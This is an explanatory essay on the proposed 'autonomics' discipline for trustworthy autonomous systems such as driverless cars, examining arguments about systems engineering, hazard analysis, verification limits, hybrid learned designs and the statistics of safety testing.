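# Do trustworthy autonomous systems need a new scientific foundation that adds data-based methods to systems engineering?

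## What is being proposed, and the terms it uses

Autonomics is a proposed engineering discipline for autonomous systems, which are machines that perceive their surroundings, choose among goals, plan and adapt with little or no human intervention. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include hospital robots, self-managing factories and self-balancing electricity grids. Computer scientists David Harel and Assaf Marron of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel and Joseph Sifakis of the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble proposed the discipline. They argue that neither established systems engineering methods nor machine learning can produce trustworthy autonomous systems alone, and that combining them requires a new scientific foundation.

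*Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2020) opens with the example of a robot that parks cars for customers. Before the robot enters service, customers and regulators can fairly ask whether it would notice a child forgotten in the car or a dog underneath it, what it would do next, and how it would react to a person running after it and yelling for it to stop. Its engineers must also answer for dangerous situations that nobody on the team thought of. They have to show not only that the software is correct but also that the robot is trustworthy, which *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023) defines as behaving as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events.

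### Systems engineering and learning from data

Systems engineering is the discipline of specifying, designing, building and checking a whole system of interacting parts. Its textbook method is the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, breaking the requirements for the whole system into requirements for subsystems and finally for each component. They build the components at the bottom, then work up the right arm, checking each component, then the subsystems, then the whole system. For the parking robot, the requirement "injure nobody" might become a limit on stopping distance, which would then be broken into requirements for the brakes and for the delay between camera and controller. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, recommends methods that follow this pattern.

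The V-model works only if engineers can state the requirements clearly at the start and divide them among components, and if correct components add up to a correct whole. Sifakis and Harel hold that autonomous systems violate these assumptions, mainly because their surroundings are too varied to list in advance. They also grant that the assumptions are unrealistic for many other complex systems, which engineers mostly build by modifying and reusing older ones, and that much of software engineering has moved to agile methods, in which design and coding proceed together. This weakens one argument for autonomics, because if engineers can make ordinary complex systems dependable even though they fit the V-model badly, a bad fit alone does not show that autonomous systems need a new theory.

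In a model-based method, engineers write down the problem and the required behaviour explicitly, so that they can analyse both. Harel and colleagues give the rule that an electrical switch must turn off when the temperature reaches 80 degrees. An engineer can read that rule, build it, test it, and point to it after an accident. They use the term broadly, for ordinary hand-written code as well as for formal diagrams. (Machine-learning researchers also call a trained network a model; in this debate the word means a description that people have written.)

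In a data-based method, which some sources call data-driven, a system's behaviour comes from observations, mainly through machine learning or statistics. For example, developers use examples to train a network to read traffic signs, because nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that could be a stop sign in rain or low sun. The network may read signs very well, but it contains no line stating why an image shows a stop sign, and engineers cannot easily specify what they require of it except by supplying more examples.

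A hybrid design combines model-based parts and learned components in one system. For example, a trained network reads the number on a speed-limit sign, and a hand-written rule keeps the car below that speed. An end-to-end system instead uses one trained network, or a chain of networks that developers train jointly, to map sensor input directly to steering and braking.

### What separates autonomous from automated

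A thermostat and a lift also run without human help, but they are automated systems, which follow a fixed control policy in a predictable setting. To distinguish automated from autonomous systems, Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, compared a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess-playing robot, a football-playing robot and a driverless car. The thermostat receives a number that needs no interpretation and switches between two modes. The chess robot must make hard choices, but it sees the whole board and the rules never change. The car meets a changing number of other road users, must interpret ambiguous images, and pursues goals that may conflict with one another and with those of other vehicles. Sifakis drew five functions from this comparison, which the later papers keep under slightly different names.

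One driving decision shows how the five functions fit together. In a scene from Sifakis and Harel, a car has three other vehicles, a pedestrian and a traffic light in view. Suppose the light turns red. Perception turns the raw sensor signals into labelled objects with positions and speeds. Reflection, which the 2020 paper calls model update, places these objects in a running model of the car and its surroundings. It also fills in from stored knowledge what the sensors cannot supply, such as how hard a given type of car can accelerate. Goal management picks a set of the car's goals that are compatible at this moment, so avoiding a collision and stopping before the line now outrank arriving on time. Planning works out the commands for a smooth deceleration and sends them to the brakes. The fifth function, which the earlier papers call self-adaptation and the 2023 paper calls knowledge management,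 works over many such decisions. It might lower the car's estimate of the road's grip after several long stops, or add to the car's stored knowledge a kind of obstacle that the designers had not foreseen.

To drive safely, a car may have to complete the whole cycle in about a tenth of a second, or about 36,000 cycles an hour. A manoeuvre takes longer than one cycle, so any new goals the car selects must be compatible with those it is still pursuing.

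In 2018 Sifakis counted a system as autonomous if it used at least one of the five functions, which includes the chess robot. The later papers require all five. They also define the fifth very loosely. It covers finding a way round an unfamiliar obstacle by trial and error, but also a vehicle revising its own goals, for instance by arranging a teleconference when it finds that its passenger cannot travel. A strict reading could exclude a car whose makers retrain its software at headquarters and send out updates.

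Today's driverless cars also provide only a limited test of the proposal. Harel and colleagues are writing about "next-generation" systems, which they expect to become prevalent only after a good number of years. Today's cars keep to an operational design domain, the stated roads, weather and speeds their makers designed them for. Sifakis and Harel accept that driving inside a restricted area greatly simplifies perception, so a good record in one mapped district cannot refute a claim about the open world, although a bad record there would strengthen it.

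The functions also apply to systems other than road vehicles. In a power grid, the short-term goal is a stable flow of energy, the medium-term goal is to absorb renewable supply and changing demand, and the long-term goal is lower cost. The difficulties are less likely than the definitions to apply to other systems, because a grid controller does not have to predict what a pedestrian will do, and nearly all the proposal's worked examples are vehicles of some kind.

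### From a definition to a call for new science

The 2018 paper offered a way to describe autonomous systems and measure how hard they are to build. In it, Sifakis complained that the debate about driverless cars focused almost exclusively on artificial intelligence, and judged that machine learning could meet only a small portion of what autonomous design requires. He cited another of his 2018 papers, *System Design in the Era of IoT*, for the argument that autonomy was making current standards for critical systems obsolete.

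In the preprint *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) then called for a discipline with its own name and asked academia and industry to build a common foundation. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* version appeared in July 2020. They propose part handbook and part research programme. The handbook would recommend practices, point to tools, offer open-source examples and help engineers choose among designs. It would be public and controlled by the community. The research would address three challenges, which they illustrate with examples of how autonomous systems make decisions.

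Specifying behaviour is hard even for one simple goal. An employer who wants to automate floor cleaning could describe the actions (where and how to sweep), the objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or the result (what the floor should look like afterwards), but would still have to specify what to do about a plugged-in lamp in the way. Specifying behaviour is harder when there are several goals. The owner of a chemical plant may want a delivery vehicle to drive carefully through a stop sign when its load is urgent, whereas the manufacturer, concerned about liability, may have programmed it to obey every sign.

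Analysis covers simulation, testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property) and validation (checking that the system does what people wanted). If an autonomous vehicle drives between two posts set barely further apart than its own width, testers learn little unless they also know how it classified the posts, because it may have misclassified one and passed through for the wrong reason. Testers also need to measure coverage, meaning how much of the system's possible behaviour their tests have exercised. Harel and colleagues regard the number of miles driven as an inadequate measure of this.

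Combining the two kinds of method raises its own questions. A rule may be enough to keep a car in its lane on a clean, well-marked motorway, but a road covered in sand may require a learned controller. The car then needs a component to detect whether the road is clean or sandy, and its designers must choose whether to build that component with rules, training or a mixture of the two. In the 2019 preprint, Harel and colleagues warned against reducing the whole proposal to this third challenge. They wrote that many of the difficulties would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, or if engineers used no learning at all.

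In 2023 Sifakis and Harel made the programme more concrete by recommending hybrid designs with model-based decision-making, simulation as the only realistic way to validate a whole system, and runtime assurance. Runtime assurance means monitoring an untrusted component while it operates and switching to a trusted one before harm occurs. Engineers then no longer have to foresee every hazard during design, but they must still use model-based methods to build the monitor and the trusted fallback. They end the article's abstract by urging new theoretical foundations.

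### Four claims, and what would test them

The argument contains four claims that can be true or false independently of one another: classical methods alone fail, learning alone fails, combining the two can work, and the combination needs new theory.

Few will dispute the claim against classical methods if it means only that nobody can write a dependable pedestrian detector by hand, and its proponents call neural networks the best current technology for perception. The claim is harder to establish if it means that requirements, decomposition, testing and certification cannot establish trust in a system once it contains learned components or works in the open world. Proofs that the necessary checks are impossible would support this stronger claim, and so would accidents in which engineers followed the accepted process faithfully and still missed the hazard. An autonomous system that passed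 existing certification and then kept a good safety record would be strong evidence against it.

The natural test of whether learning alone is enough is the record of end-to-end systems. Repeated failures that nobody could predict or trace to a cause would support the proposal. A crash rate well below that of human drivers, measured over a long enough distance and open to outside examination, would count against it. Harel and colleagues would probably not accept that test as it stands. In 2019 they criticised manufacturers who treat a hundred million miles without an accident as proof of safety, because outsiders need more information to judge how likely a vehicle is to meet an untested situation and mishandle it. So part of the dispute is whether a good record is enough to justify trust.

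One convincing example in use would almost be enough to show that a combination can work. Hybrids that kept failing where their components connect would cast doubt on this, for example if the component that identifies sandy roads kept switching control to the wrong component.

The claim that new theory is needed is the hardest of the four to test, and without it the proposal is sensible advice but not new science. It is also in tension with the claim that a combination can work, because every hybrid that engineers build successfully with existing theory supports that claim and weakens the case for a new foundation. Evidence of the need would be a failure that competent teams keep repeating because they lack a concept, such as an agreed measure of coverage. Accidents caused by neglect of known practice point instead to a lack of discipline, which new theory would not fix.

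Harel and colleagues' proposal has a weak and a strong reading, and their writing supports both. On the weak reading, autonomics is a set of useful extensions that would speed up the deployment and acceptance of good systems, as they say it would. On the strong reading, there can be no trust without new theory. They come close to saying this in the 2019 preprint, where they write that the required trustworthiness cannot be achieved with current practices. Yet in the same preprint they concede that insurance and the courts may allow deployment without any technical breakthrough, and that keeping a human responsible for the final decision is another option. Autonomous cars could therefore become common without settling whether the strong reading is true.

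Their position on existing engineering is similarly mixed. In 2019 they wrote that classical software and systems engineering must be "thoroughly revised", but also that the foundation should not rewrite well-accepted principles. In 2020 they changed "revised" to "enhanced" and said the foundation should not rewrite those principles "initially", because they feared that too broad an effort would obscure the real innovations. So they plan to extend the existing principles first, and to rewrite them later if something better turns up.

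This makes their position closer than their rhetoric suggests to one of the two rival views, that engineers need no new science and can extend existing methods step by step. They would do so through new standards, added safeguards and safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The other rival view is that learning at scale is enough, so that with sufficient data, computing power and network size, systems will behave competently and safely without hand-written models.

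### The proposal in 2026

The most recent statement, from September 2026, is *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), which Sifakis wrote alone. He again recommends combining machine learning with explicit, rule-based reasoning, which he calls symbolic AI. The word "autonomics" now appears only in his list of references, and he describes the goal as a framework that "updates and extends traditional systems engineering", which matches the weak reading. His criticism of AI is as strong as before, however. He writes that it now supplies the building blocks of intelligent systems but not the principles for designing them reliably. Safety-critical tasks need failure rates of about 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, or one failure in a hundred million hours, and he judges that AI components cannot currently achieve this.

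Sifakis has rearranged the five functions into three modules around a store of knowledge. A perception module interprets the world. A reactive module predicts what may happen next and decides what to do. A proactive module, the main addition, monitors the machine's own condition. For example, when a driverless car's battery falls below 15 per cent, this module lists the options (one charging station, another, or a return to base), selects the best under the applicable rules and preferences, and passes the choice to the reactive module as a new goal. Sifakis calls the design a theoretical model and reports no system built on it. He dismisses the faith in scale as a "technically unfounded gamble", but his only reference is a personal communication, so the case for scale should be taken from its own advocates.

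The larger change is to the definition of trustworthiness. The older definition is about behaviour, and Sifakis adds what he calls cognitive properties, which an observer cannot determine from behaviour alone. For example, if a car runs a red light, an observer cannot tell whether it lacked the rule or had the rule but gave something else priority. Finding out requires inspecting the car's stored knowledge and following its reasoning. Sifakis concludes that engineers should not deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can verify these properties, and he admits that verifying them is extremely difficult, if not impossible, at present.

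The addition changes the second of the four claims, that learning alone fails. If trust requires knowledge that an inspector can read, an end-to-end network fails by definition, however few people it injures, and no evidence could disprove the claim. A hybrid whose decisions rest on explicit rules at least gives the inspector something to examine, but by his account no current system passes. The definition of 2018 and 2023 requires a system to behave as expected despite faults, misuse and surprises, so tests, crash records and investigations could still count for or against the claim.

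## Arguments from theory that classical methods cannot cope

The claim that classical methods alone fail rests mostly on reasoning about what they demand of engineers. Sifakis and Harel argue that engineers cannot complete the requirements, list the hazards, or verify systems with an unlimited number of interacting agents, and that machines lack the common sense to read a situation. Critics have a reply to each argument, and some replies are much stronger than others.

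### Requirements that nobody can complete or divide

The V-model needs requirements that are complete at the start and that engineers can divide among components. Sifakis and Harel argue that neither condition can be met for driving on open roads, and conclude that the V-model does not apply to autonomous systems. The less obvious problem is dividing the requirements, because much of what a car should do is not the job of any particular component.

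Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, illustrates the problem of decomposition with 28 "behavioural competencies" for self-driving cars, taken from the California PATH research project. One of them is to respond to citizens directing traffic after a crash. To verify it, engineers would have to turn it into properties that involve physical quantities, discrete events and the geometry of the scene as the sensors measure it. Those properties would have to distinguish a bystander waving cars past a wreck from one waving to a friend. Sifakis thinks decomposing the list is probably an insurmountable problem.

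Other entries on the same list are much easier. A safe following distance, for example, depends on speed, reaction time and braking force. Sifakis and Harel accept that engineers can usually formalise short-term goals such as collision avoidance and meet them with established control theory. They consider medium-term goals, such as overtaking or crossing a junction, the hardest because the car must stay safe throughout a manoeuvre while its surroundings change unpredictably. Researchers have made some progress even on these. In 2018 Sifakis described traffic rules as dynamic and hard to formalise, but by 2023 he and Harel cited several groups that had written rules for motorways and uncontrolled intersections in formal logic. Some requirements are still hard to formalise, but fewer than the argument implies.

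Engineers can also work without complete requirements, because agile methods let them revise the requirements after seeing each version. Harel and colleagues say agile methods are popular partly because users cannot state some needs until they see a prototype that fails to meet them. Revising requirements would work in one of their own examples, in which a delivery vehicle repeats its route so precisely that it wears away the grass. Few engineers would think to forbid this in advance, but they could add a requirement to vary the route once they saw the damage.

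Sifakis is unimpressed by agile methods and writes that their main merit is their criticism of the V-model. His better objection is that the rules for critical systems require makers to establish trustworthiness at design time and forbid them to modify the product afterwards. Aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, because they certify the aircraft together with its hardware. Tesla, by contrast, was updating the software in its cars about once a month. Evidence of safety applies to a particular version, so makers have to ask again after every revision whether the system is safe.

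Agile methods therefore help engineers work out the requirements, but do not show them how to prove that the latest version is safe enough. Sifakis says an aircraft must have no more than about 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour, while ordinary "best-effort" systems may have as many as 10<sup>-4</sup>. He adds that each further gain in reliability may raise costs exponentially, and that critical-system methods work only for small systems, of some hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The argument about requirements does not establish whether engineers have the money and techniques to repeat such an effort for every release.

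### Hazards that nobody can list

Engineers traditionally make a system dependable by listing what could go wrong and, for each item, building a mechanism that detects the fault, contains it and recovers from it. This works only if the list is close to complete and short enough to act on. Sifakis and Harel argue that the surroundings of an autonomous system produce too many hazards, in too many combinations, for engineers to handle them all at design time. In support, they cite 37 cases in an American "failure typology" for light vehicles and 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles.

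The 37 cases are types of situation that occur just before a crash, not failures. They come from *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research*, a 2007 US government report, and account for about 5,942,000 police-reported crashes. Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues later found, in *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (2019), that nine groups of scenarios covered 94 per cent of fatal crashes and 89 per cent of all police-reported ones. These figures count against the claim that classical methods cannot cope, since a short list covers most crashes. But they mostly describe human drivers, and machines may crash in other ways. The categories are also very broad. A category for animals, for example, includes any deer on any road. Sifakis and Harel say that many of the 37 are hard to analyse because they result from chance events or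 from the actions of people and animals.

The figure of 176 comes from a safety analysis of a fully automated car under development at Continental, a German automotive company. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) describe the method behind it in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis. She objected that traditional methods treat an accident as a chain of failures and try to prevent those failures. STPA instead treats safety as a control problem. An accident can happen when a controller gives a harmful command or omits a necessary one, even if every component works as designed.

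In one of the team's examples, a car is driving fast on a motorway with traffic ahead. The analysts first identify the accident they want to prevent, a collision with something in front, and hazards that could lead to it, such as failing to detect a moving obstacle. They then draw a diagram of the controllers and their commands. The driving software sends a trajectory (a timed series of positions, speeds and accelerations) to a motion controller. The motion controller sends requests to the engine, brakes and steering, and sensors report back.

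For each command in the diagram, the analysts consider four ways it could cause harm. The controller may fail to give the command, give an incorrect one, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too short or too long a time. For example, the software may provide no valid trajectory while the car is driving too fast on a motorway. The analysts therefore add a safety constraint that the software must always provide a valid trajectory on a motorway. Finally, they look for possible causes, such as wrong signals from a remote server due to poor communication, and add a constraint that correct data must arrive without delay.

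Abdulkhaleq and colleagues identified 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. The unsafe control actions are the most relevant to Sifakis and Harel's argument. A car can meet an unlimited number of situations, but its software issues only a few kinds of command. Analysts using STPA check four ways each command can go wrong, so they have a finite table to complete. The unlimited situations are still a problem when the analysts look for causes, because they cannot tell whether the 129 scenarios are the only ones. They also need a list of the conditions that make a command unsafe, such as the type of road, and the team found no guidance in STPA on how to draw it up.

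Their study also has weaknesses. Some of the constraints only restate what the engineers want. For example, one requires the car to receive correct data all the time but doesn't include a way to achieve this. The team did not test whether the analysis made the car safer, and it left an empirical evaluation with Continental's safety engineers for later.

Sifakis and Harel class STPA among the most sophisticated methods of risk analysis but say that such methods are hard to apply to autonomous systems. They are right that no analyst can certify a list of hazards as complete, and combinations make the task much harder, since 176 hazards form 15,400 possible pairs. But the 176 hazards are poor evidence that analysis fails, because the engineers who identified them used them to derive safety constraints and judged the method effective and efficient.

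The Continental study contains better evidence for a gap in existing practice. ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. A fully automated car has no driver to take over, so the team had to give every event the worst rating for controllability, and that factor no longer helped to distinguish events. Rueß (2022) says in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* that safety engineering in general is restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined settings and usually relies on a human operator as the last resort, as with aircraft autopilots. Both points concern current practice, which engineers could change without a new science.

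### Systems with any number of agents

The argument from verification, the most mathematical of the four, concerns proofs about a whole system, such as a proof that no two cars ever occupy the same place. Sifakis and Harel say that the difficulty of building a system is the product of its reactive complexity and its architectural complexity.

Reactive complexity is the difficulty of a component's interaction with its surroundings. It is lowest for a program that turns an input into an output and stops. It is higher for a program that processes a continuous stream, such as a video encoder, and higher still for software that must respond to a physical environment in real time. It is highest for cyber-physical components, which combine software with the physical objects it controls, so engineers must describe both together.

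Architectural complexity is the difficulty of coordinating the components:

| Architecture | What can vary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing: the components and their positions are fixed | Controllers in a smart building |
| Parametric | The number of components, which is known at the start | Token ring network |
| Dynamic | Components can also appear and disappear | Clients connecting to a server |
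| Mobile | Components can also move | Mobile telephone network |
| Self-organising | The rules of coordination also change with a component's place in the group | Cars forming a platoon |

Self-driving cars are at the top of both scales. Sifakis and Harel point out that verification methods that work for static systems run into undecidability once the architecture is parametric, even if each component has finitely many states. They conclude that formal verification of the global properties of autonomous systems is "not feasible".

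A type of question is undecidable if no single procedure can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Questions about a fixed number of finite-state components are decidable. If each car can be in ten states, four cars have 10,000 joint states, and a computer can check them all. Twenty cars have 10<sup>20</sup>, which is far too many to check in practice, but an exhaustive search would still end eventually. An exhaustive search cannot show that a property holds for every possible number of cars, because there are infinitely many systems to check.

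In 1986, Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved the original theorem, that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite-state systems, whether all its members have a given property. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program, whether it eventually stops. For example, a row of *n* simple components, each storing one symbol of a program's memory, can run the program for as long as it needs no more than *n* symbols. A program that stops uses only a finite amount of memory, so some row is long enough to run it to the end, whereas no row can finish a program that never stops. An algorithm that could always decide whether some row reaches the end could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

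The theorem rules out a universal method, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular family of systems. For example, no program can decide for any given program whether it will stop, but a program that counts down from ten clearly will. Sifakis himself was more cautious in 2018. He called parametric verification intractable even for very simple systems, but thought it worth pursuing with semi-decision methods, which may find an answer but may also run for ever. He also thought that, although a plan may not exist in an infinite or very complex environment, looking a limited number of steps ahead may be enough for simple safety goals.

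For some families of systems, checking a few small systems is enough to show whether a property holds at every size. The table's example of a parametric architecture is a token ring, in which stations arranged in a circle pass around a token and only the station holding it may act. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that when the stations are identical and the token carries no other information, engineers can establish many properties of every ring by checking rings of no more than five stations. The other stations affect any two stations only by delaying the token's return, and adding more stations only lengthens that delay.

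Some properties of traffic are as local as those of a token ring, although traffic is less orderly. Suppose each car in a queue keeps enough distance to stop even if the car ahead brakes as hard as any car can. A proof for one car and the car ahead of it then covers a queue of any length, because every rear-end collision involves two neighbours. A later section describes a compositional safety result for autopilots that extends from single vehicles to traffic as a whole in a similar way.

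Such proofs depend on the property, and Sifakis and Harel give a simple example of safe parts forming a faulty system. Four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment, and each must give way to the car on its right. Every car obeys the rule, so all four wait indefinitely. Testing each car alone would reveal no mistake.

The cars in this example stop making progress but do not collide, so it does not show that safe cars can add up to dangerous traffic. Engineers would need to add a requirement that some car eventually moves. Classical methods handle this case easily, because a computer can search the joint states of four cars and find the deadlock. Designers can then add a tie-break, such as having each car wait for a random time before it tries again. Cases that nobody has thought to model are harder, especially where vehicles come from different makers. *Applying systems-theoretic process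 analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) recommends STPA for such traffic, because the vehicles depend on one another even though different companies may have designed them.

Undecidability is probably not the main obstacle in practice. To verify a system, engineers need a faithful model of it and its surroundings, and a precise statement of the property they want to check. Sifakis notes that they have no such statement for a network that learned to tell dogs from cats. This difficulty does not depend on the number of agents, since it arises even for a single car with a single camera. It is a form of the argument about requirements.

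For systems other than road vehicles, the theorem matters only where the number of components is not fixed, so it does not apply to a smart building with a fixed set of controllers. It could apply to an electricity grid that households join with their own panels and batteries, although the rules by which these components interact may be simple enough to make the problem decidable.

### Machines that lack common sense

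Sifakis and Harel also argue that machines cannot match people at understanding situations. People reason upwards from what they see to concepts, and downwards from concepts to what they expect to see, but machine learning, they say, only works upwards. They cite a 2021 news report that Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, had mistaken the moon for a yellow traffic light. They say a person could never make this mistake, because people know that traffic lights are not in the sky. A person can recognise a stop sign half covered in snow from its size, colour and position, whereas a network must be trained on signs in every kind of weather.

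Sifakis and Harel overstate the contrast between people and machines, since people have mistaken the planet Venus for an aircraft. Mistaking the moon for a traffic light is also better evidence against learning alone than against classical methods, because learned perception failed. It would count against classical methods only if nobody could write down the missing knowledge, and here engineers could write down enough of it. A rule that compares each detected light with a map of known traffic lights would reject the moon, and Sifakis and Harel recommend detailed maps for purposes of this kind. The example therefore supports hybrid designs, although a rule that prevents one mistake does not give a system common sense.

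Their claim about machine learning is out of date. When they finished revising the article in June 2022, they took the slow progress in analysing the meaning of natural language as a sign of how hard the problem was. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, five months before the article appeared in print. Developers have since built driving software around vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together. Such a network can use what people have written about moons and traffic lights to interpret an image, so learned systems are no longer limited to reasoning upwards from pixels.

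These models may still not be dependable enough to drive. A network may correctly answer that traffic lights are not in the sky and still sometimes mislabel the moon. Developers can find out how often this happens only by testing the network on many scenes. The original argument was that machines lack a kind of knowledge, but the remaining question is how reliably they use it.

The proposal is also unclear about how much intelligence an autonomous system needs. In the 2019 preprint of *Autonomics*, Harel and colleagues write that trustworthy autonomous systems do not require "strong AI", meaning general methods for deciding complex combinations of goals, but their conclusion describes the goals of such systems as reflecting a transition from narrow to general AI. In 2023 Sifakis and Harel set a very demanding standard called a replacement game, which an agent passes if it takes over a person's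 role in a large organisation and a human tester cannot detect the change.

The two positions are compatible if a system needs broad understanding within one job but not outside it. Even within a job, designers can sometimes provide a substitute for common sense. Harel and colleagues imagine a worker who drops a contact lens in front of a delivery vehicle that cannot detect the lens. The vehicle would need a lot of knowledge to work out why the worker is kneeling on the floor, but much less to obey a stop signal. A robot in a crowded hospital corridor needs almost as much such understanding as a car, while a grid controller needs little because its inputs are mostly measurements.

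### Proof without measurement

A theoretical argument can refute a universal claim without data. The example of the four cars at the junction shows that correct parts do not always make a working whole, and the 1986 theorem shows that no single procedure can verify every system of every size. A manufacturer's good safety record would not change either result.

We cannot work out from these arguments how often a system will fail. If a list of hazards is incomplete, an unlisted hazard might occur every day or once a century. Sifakis and Harel say that engineers will probably not be able to give autonomous systems the level of confidence expected of aircraft, about 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour of flight. That claim is about a failure rate, and none of the four arguments includes a rate from which it could follow. Human drivers also work from incomplete lists of hazards and without proofs,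 and regulators judge them by tests and records.

Proofs that a system is correct have a similar limit. Harel and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Donald Knuth warned of bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". They take this to mean that testing can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to specify, and so a proof would miss. Engineers therefore have to run the system and count its failures, using statistics to work out how much they must run it before they can draw conclusions from the count.

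## Statistical limits on what test data can prove

A system that has never failed in testing may still fail later, and the length of the test limits how low a failure rate its makers can claim. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and failures in different hours are independent. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is then *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>.

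Testers who have seen no failures in *n* hours can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. By convention, testers rule out rates that make this probability less than 5 per cent. Setting *e*<sup>−λ*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a claim that the rate is at most three failures per thousand hours. Requiring 99 per cent confidence raises the limit only to 4.6/*n*.

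### One failure in a billion hours

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider the aviation target of fewer than 10<sup>-9</sup> catastrophic failures per hour reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically, and each aircraft has many such systems. To support the target by testing alone, engineers would need 3 divided by 10<sup>-9</sup>, or 3 billion, hours of testing without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one unit, or 342 years with a thousand identical units.

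NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure if the chance of failure in a ten-hour flight were one in a billion. The wait would be 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000.

Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut in which engineers repair each fault as it appears, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. The wait grows because engineers find and repair the most frequent faults first, which leaves faults that rarely appear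 in testing.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion inputs. But an input that causes one version to fail is probably difficult, and so more likely to make another fail. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Engineers could measure how often versions fail together, but at these rates the measurement would take as long as testing the whole system.

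Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit from a different starting point. If an observer knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another *t* hours without failing is one half. That observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and then claims even odds of a million more must have been almost that confident before the test began.

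The limit is much looser for a slow system that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. A program that sets an electricity grid's schedule once a day might benefit, if testers could also check its answers quickly. But a flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, and a driverless car works at a similar pace.

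### One death in a hundred million miles

The death rate for human drivers is an easier standard to test against than aviation's because it is more lenient. For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, the formula requires 300 million miles without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the American research institute RAND, used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and obtained 275 million miles. In the study's example, 100 cars driving day and night, all year, at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

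The number of miles depends on the kind of harm and on what the test has to show:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
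| The rate is 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A failure-free test requires the fewest miles, but even a good car is likely to fail it. A car whose true death rate equals the benchmark has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car must be more than four times as safe as the benchmark to have an even chance. If one death occurs during the test, the required distance rises by more than half.

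Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent takes much longer, because the relative uncertainty of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this precision requires 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The 11 billion miles in the last row give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 20 per cent. Detecting an improvement of 5 per cent would take 215 billion miles.

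Kalra and Paddock made several assumptions that favour the testers. They treated the human death rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and their formulas hold only if the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout. Their benchmark covers all road vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about twenty times the overall rate, so a comparison with cars alone would need more miles. Their fleet of 100 was larger than any that existed at the time, but companies have since built much larger ones. A fleet of 3,000 cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months but would need about 17 years to cover 11 billion.

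Their conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" therefore holds best for deaths and for testing done before a car goes on sale. A company that already carries passengers can collect enough miles to compare injuries and crashes, and a later section examines those records. But collecting those miles exposes the public to a system whose safety the company has not yet proved.

### Starting from what engineers already know

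Engineers review a car's design, test its parts and run it in simulation before it goes on the road, but the formula 3/*n* does not include this evidence. Bayesian statistics uses it to set a prior, which is the assessor's probabilities for different failure rates before the road test, and updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate. A Bayesian figure of 95 per cent is the assessor's probability that the failure rate is below the limit, whereas the 95 per cent behind 3/*n* is how often an unsafe system would fail the test.

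A detailed prior can contain guesses that the assessor cannot defend. With few or no failures in the data, those guesses largely determine the answer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore ask the assessor to state only a little, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car meets a stated engineering goal. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and their method, conservative Bayesian inference, finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

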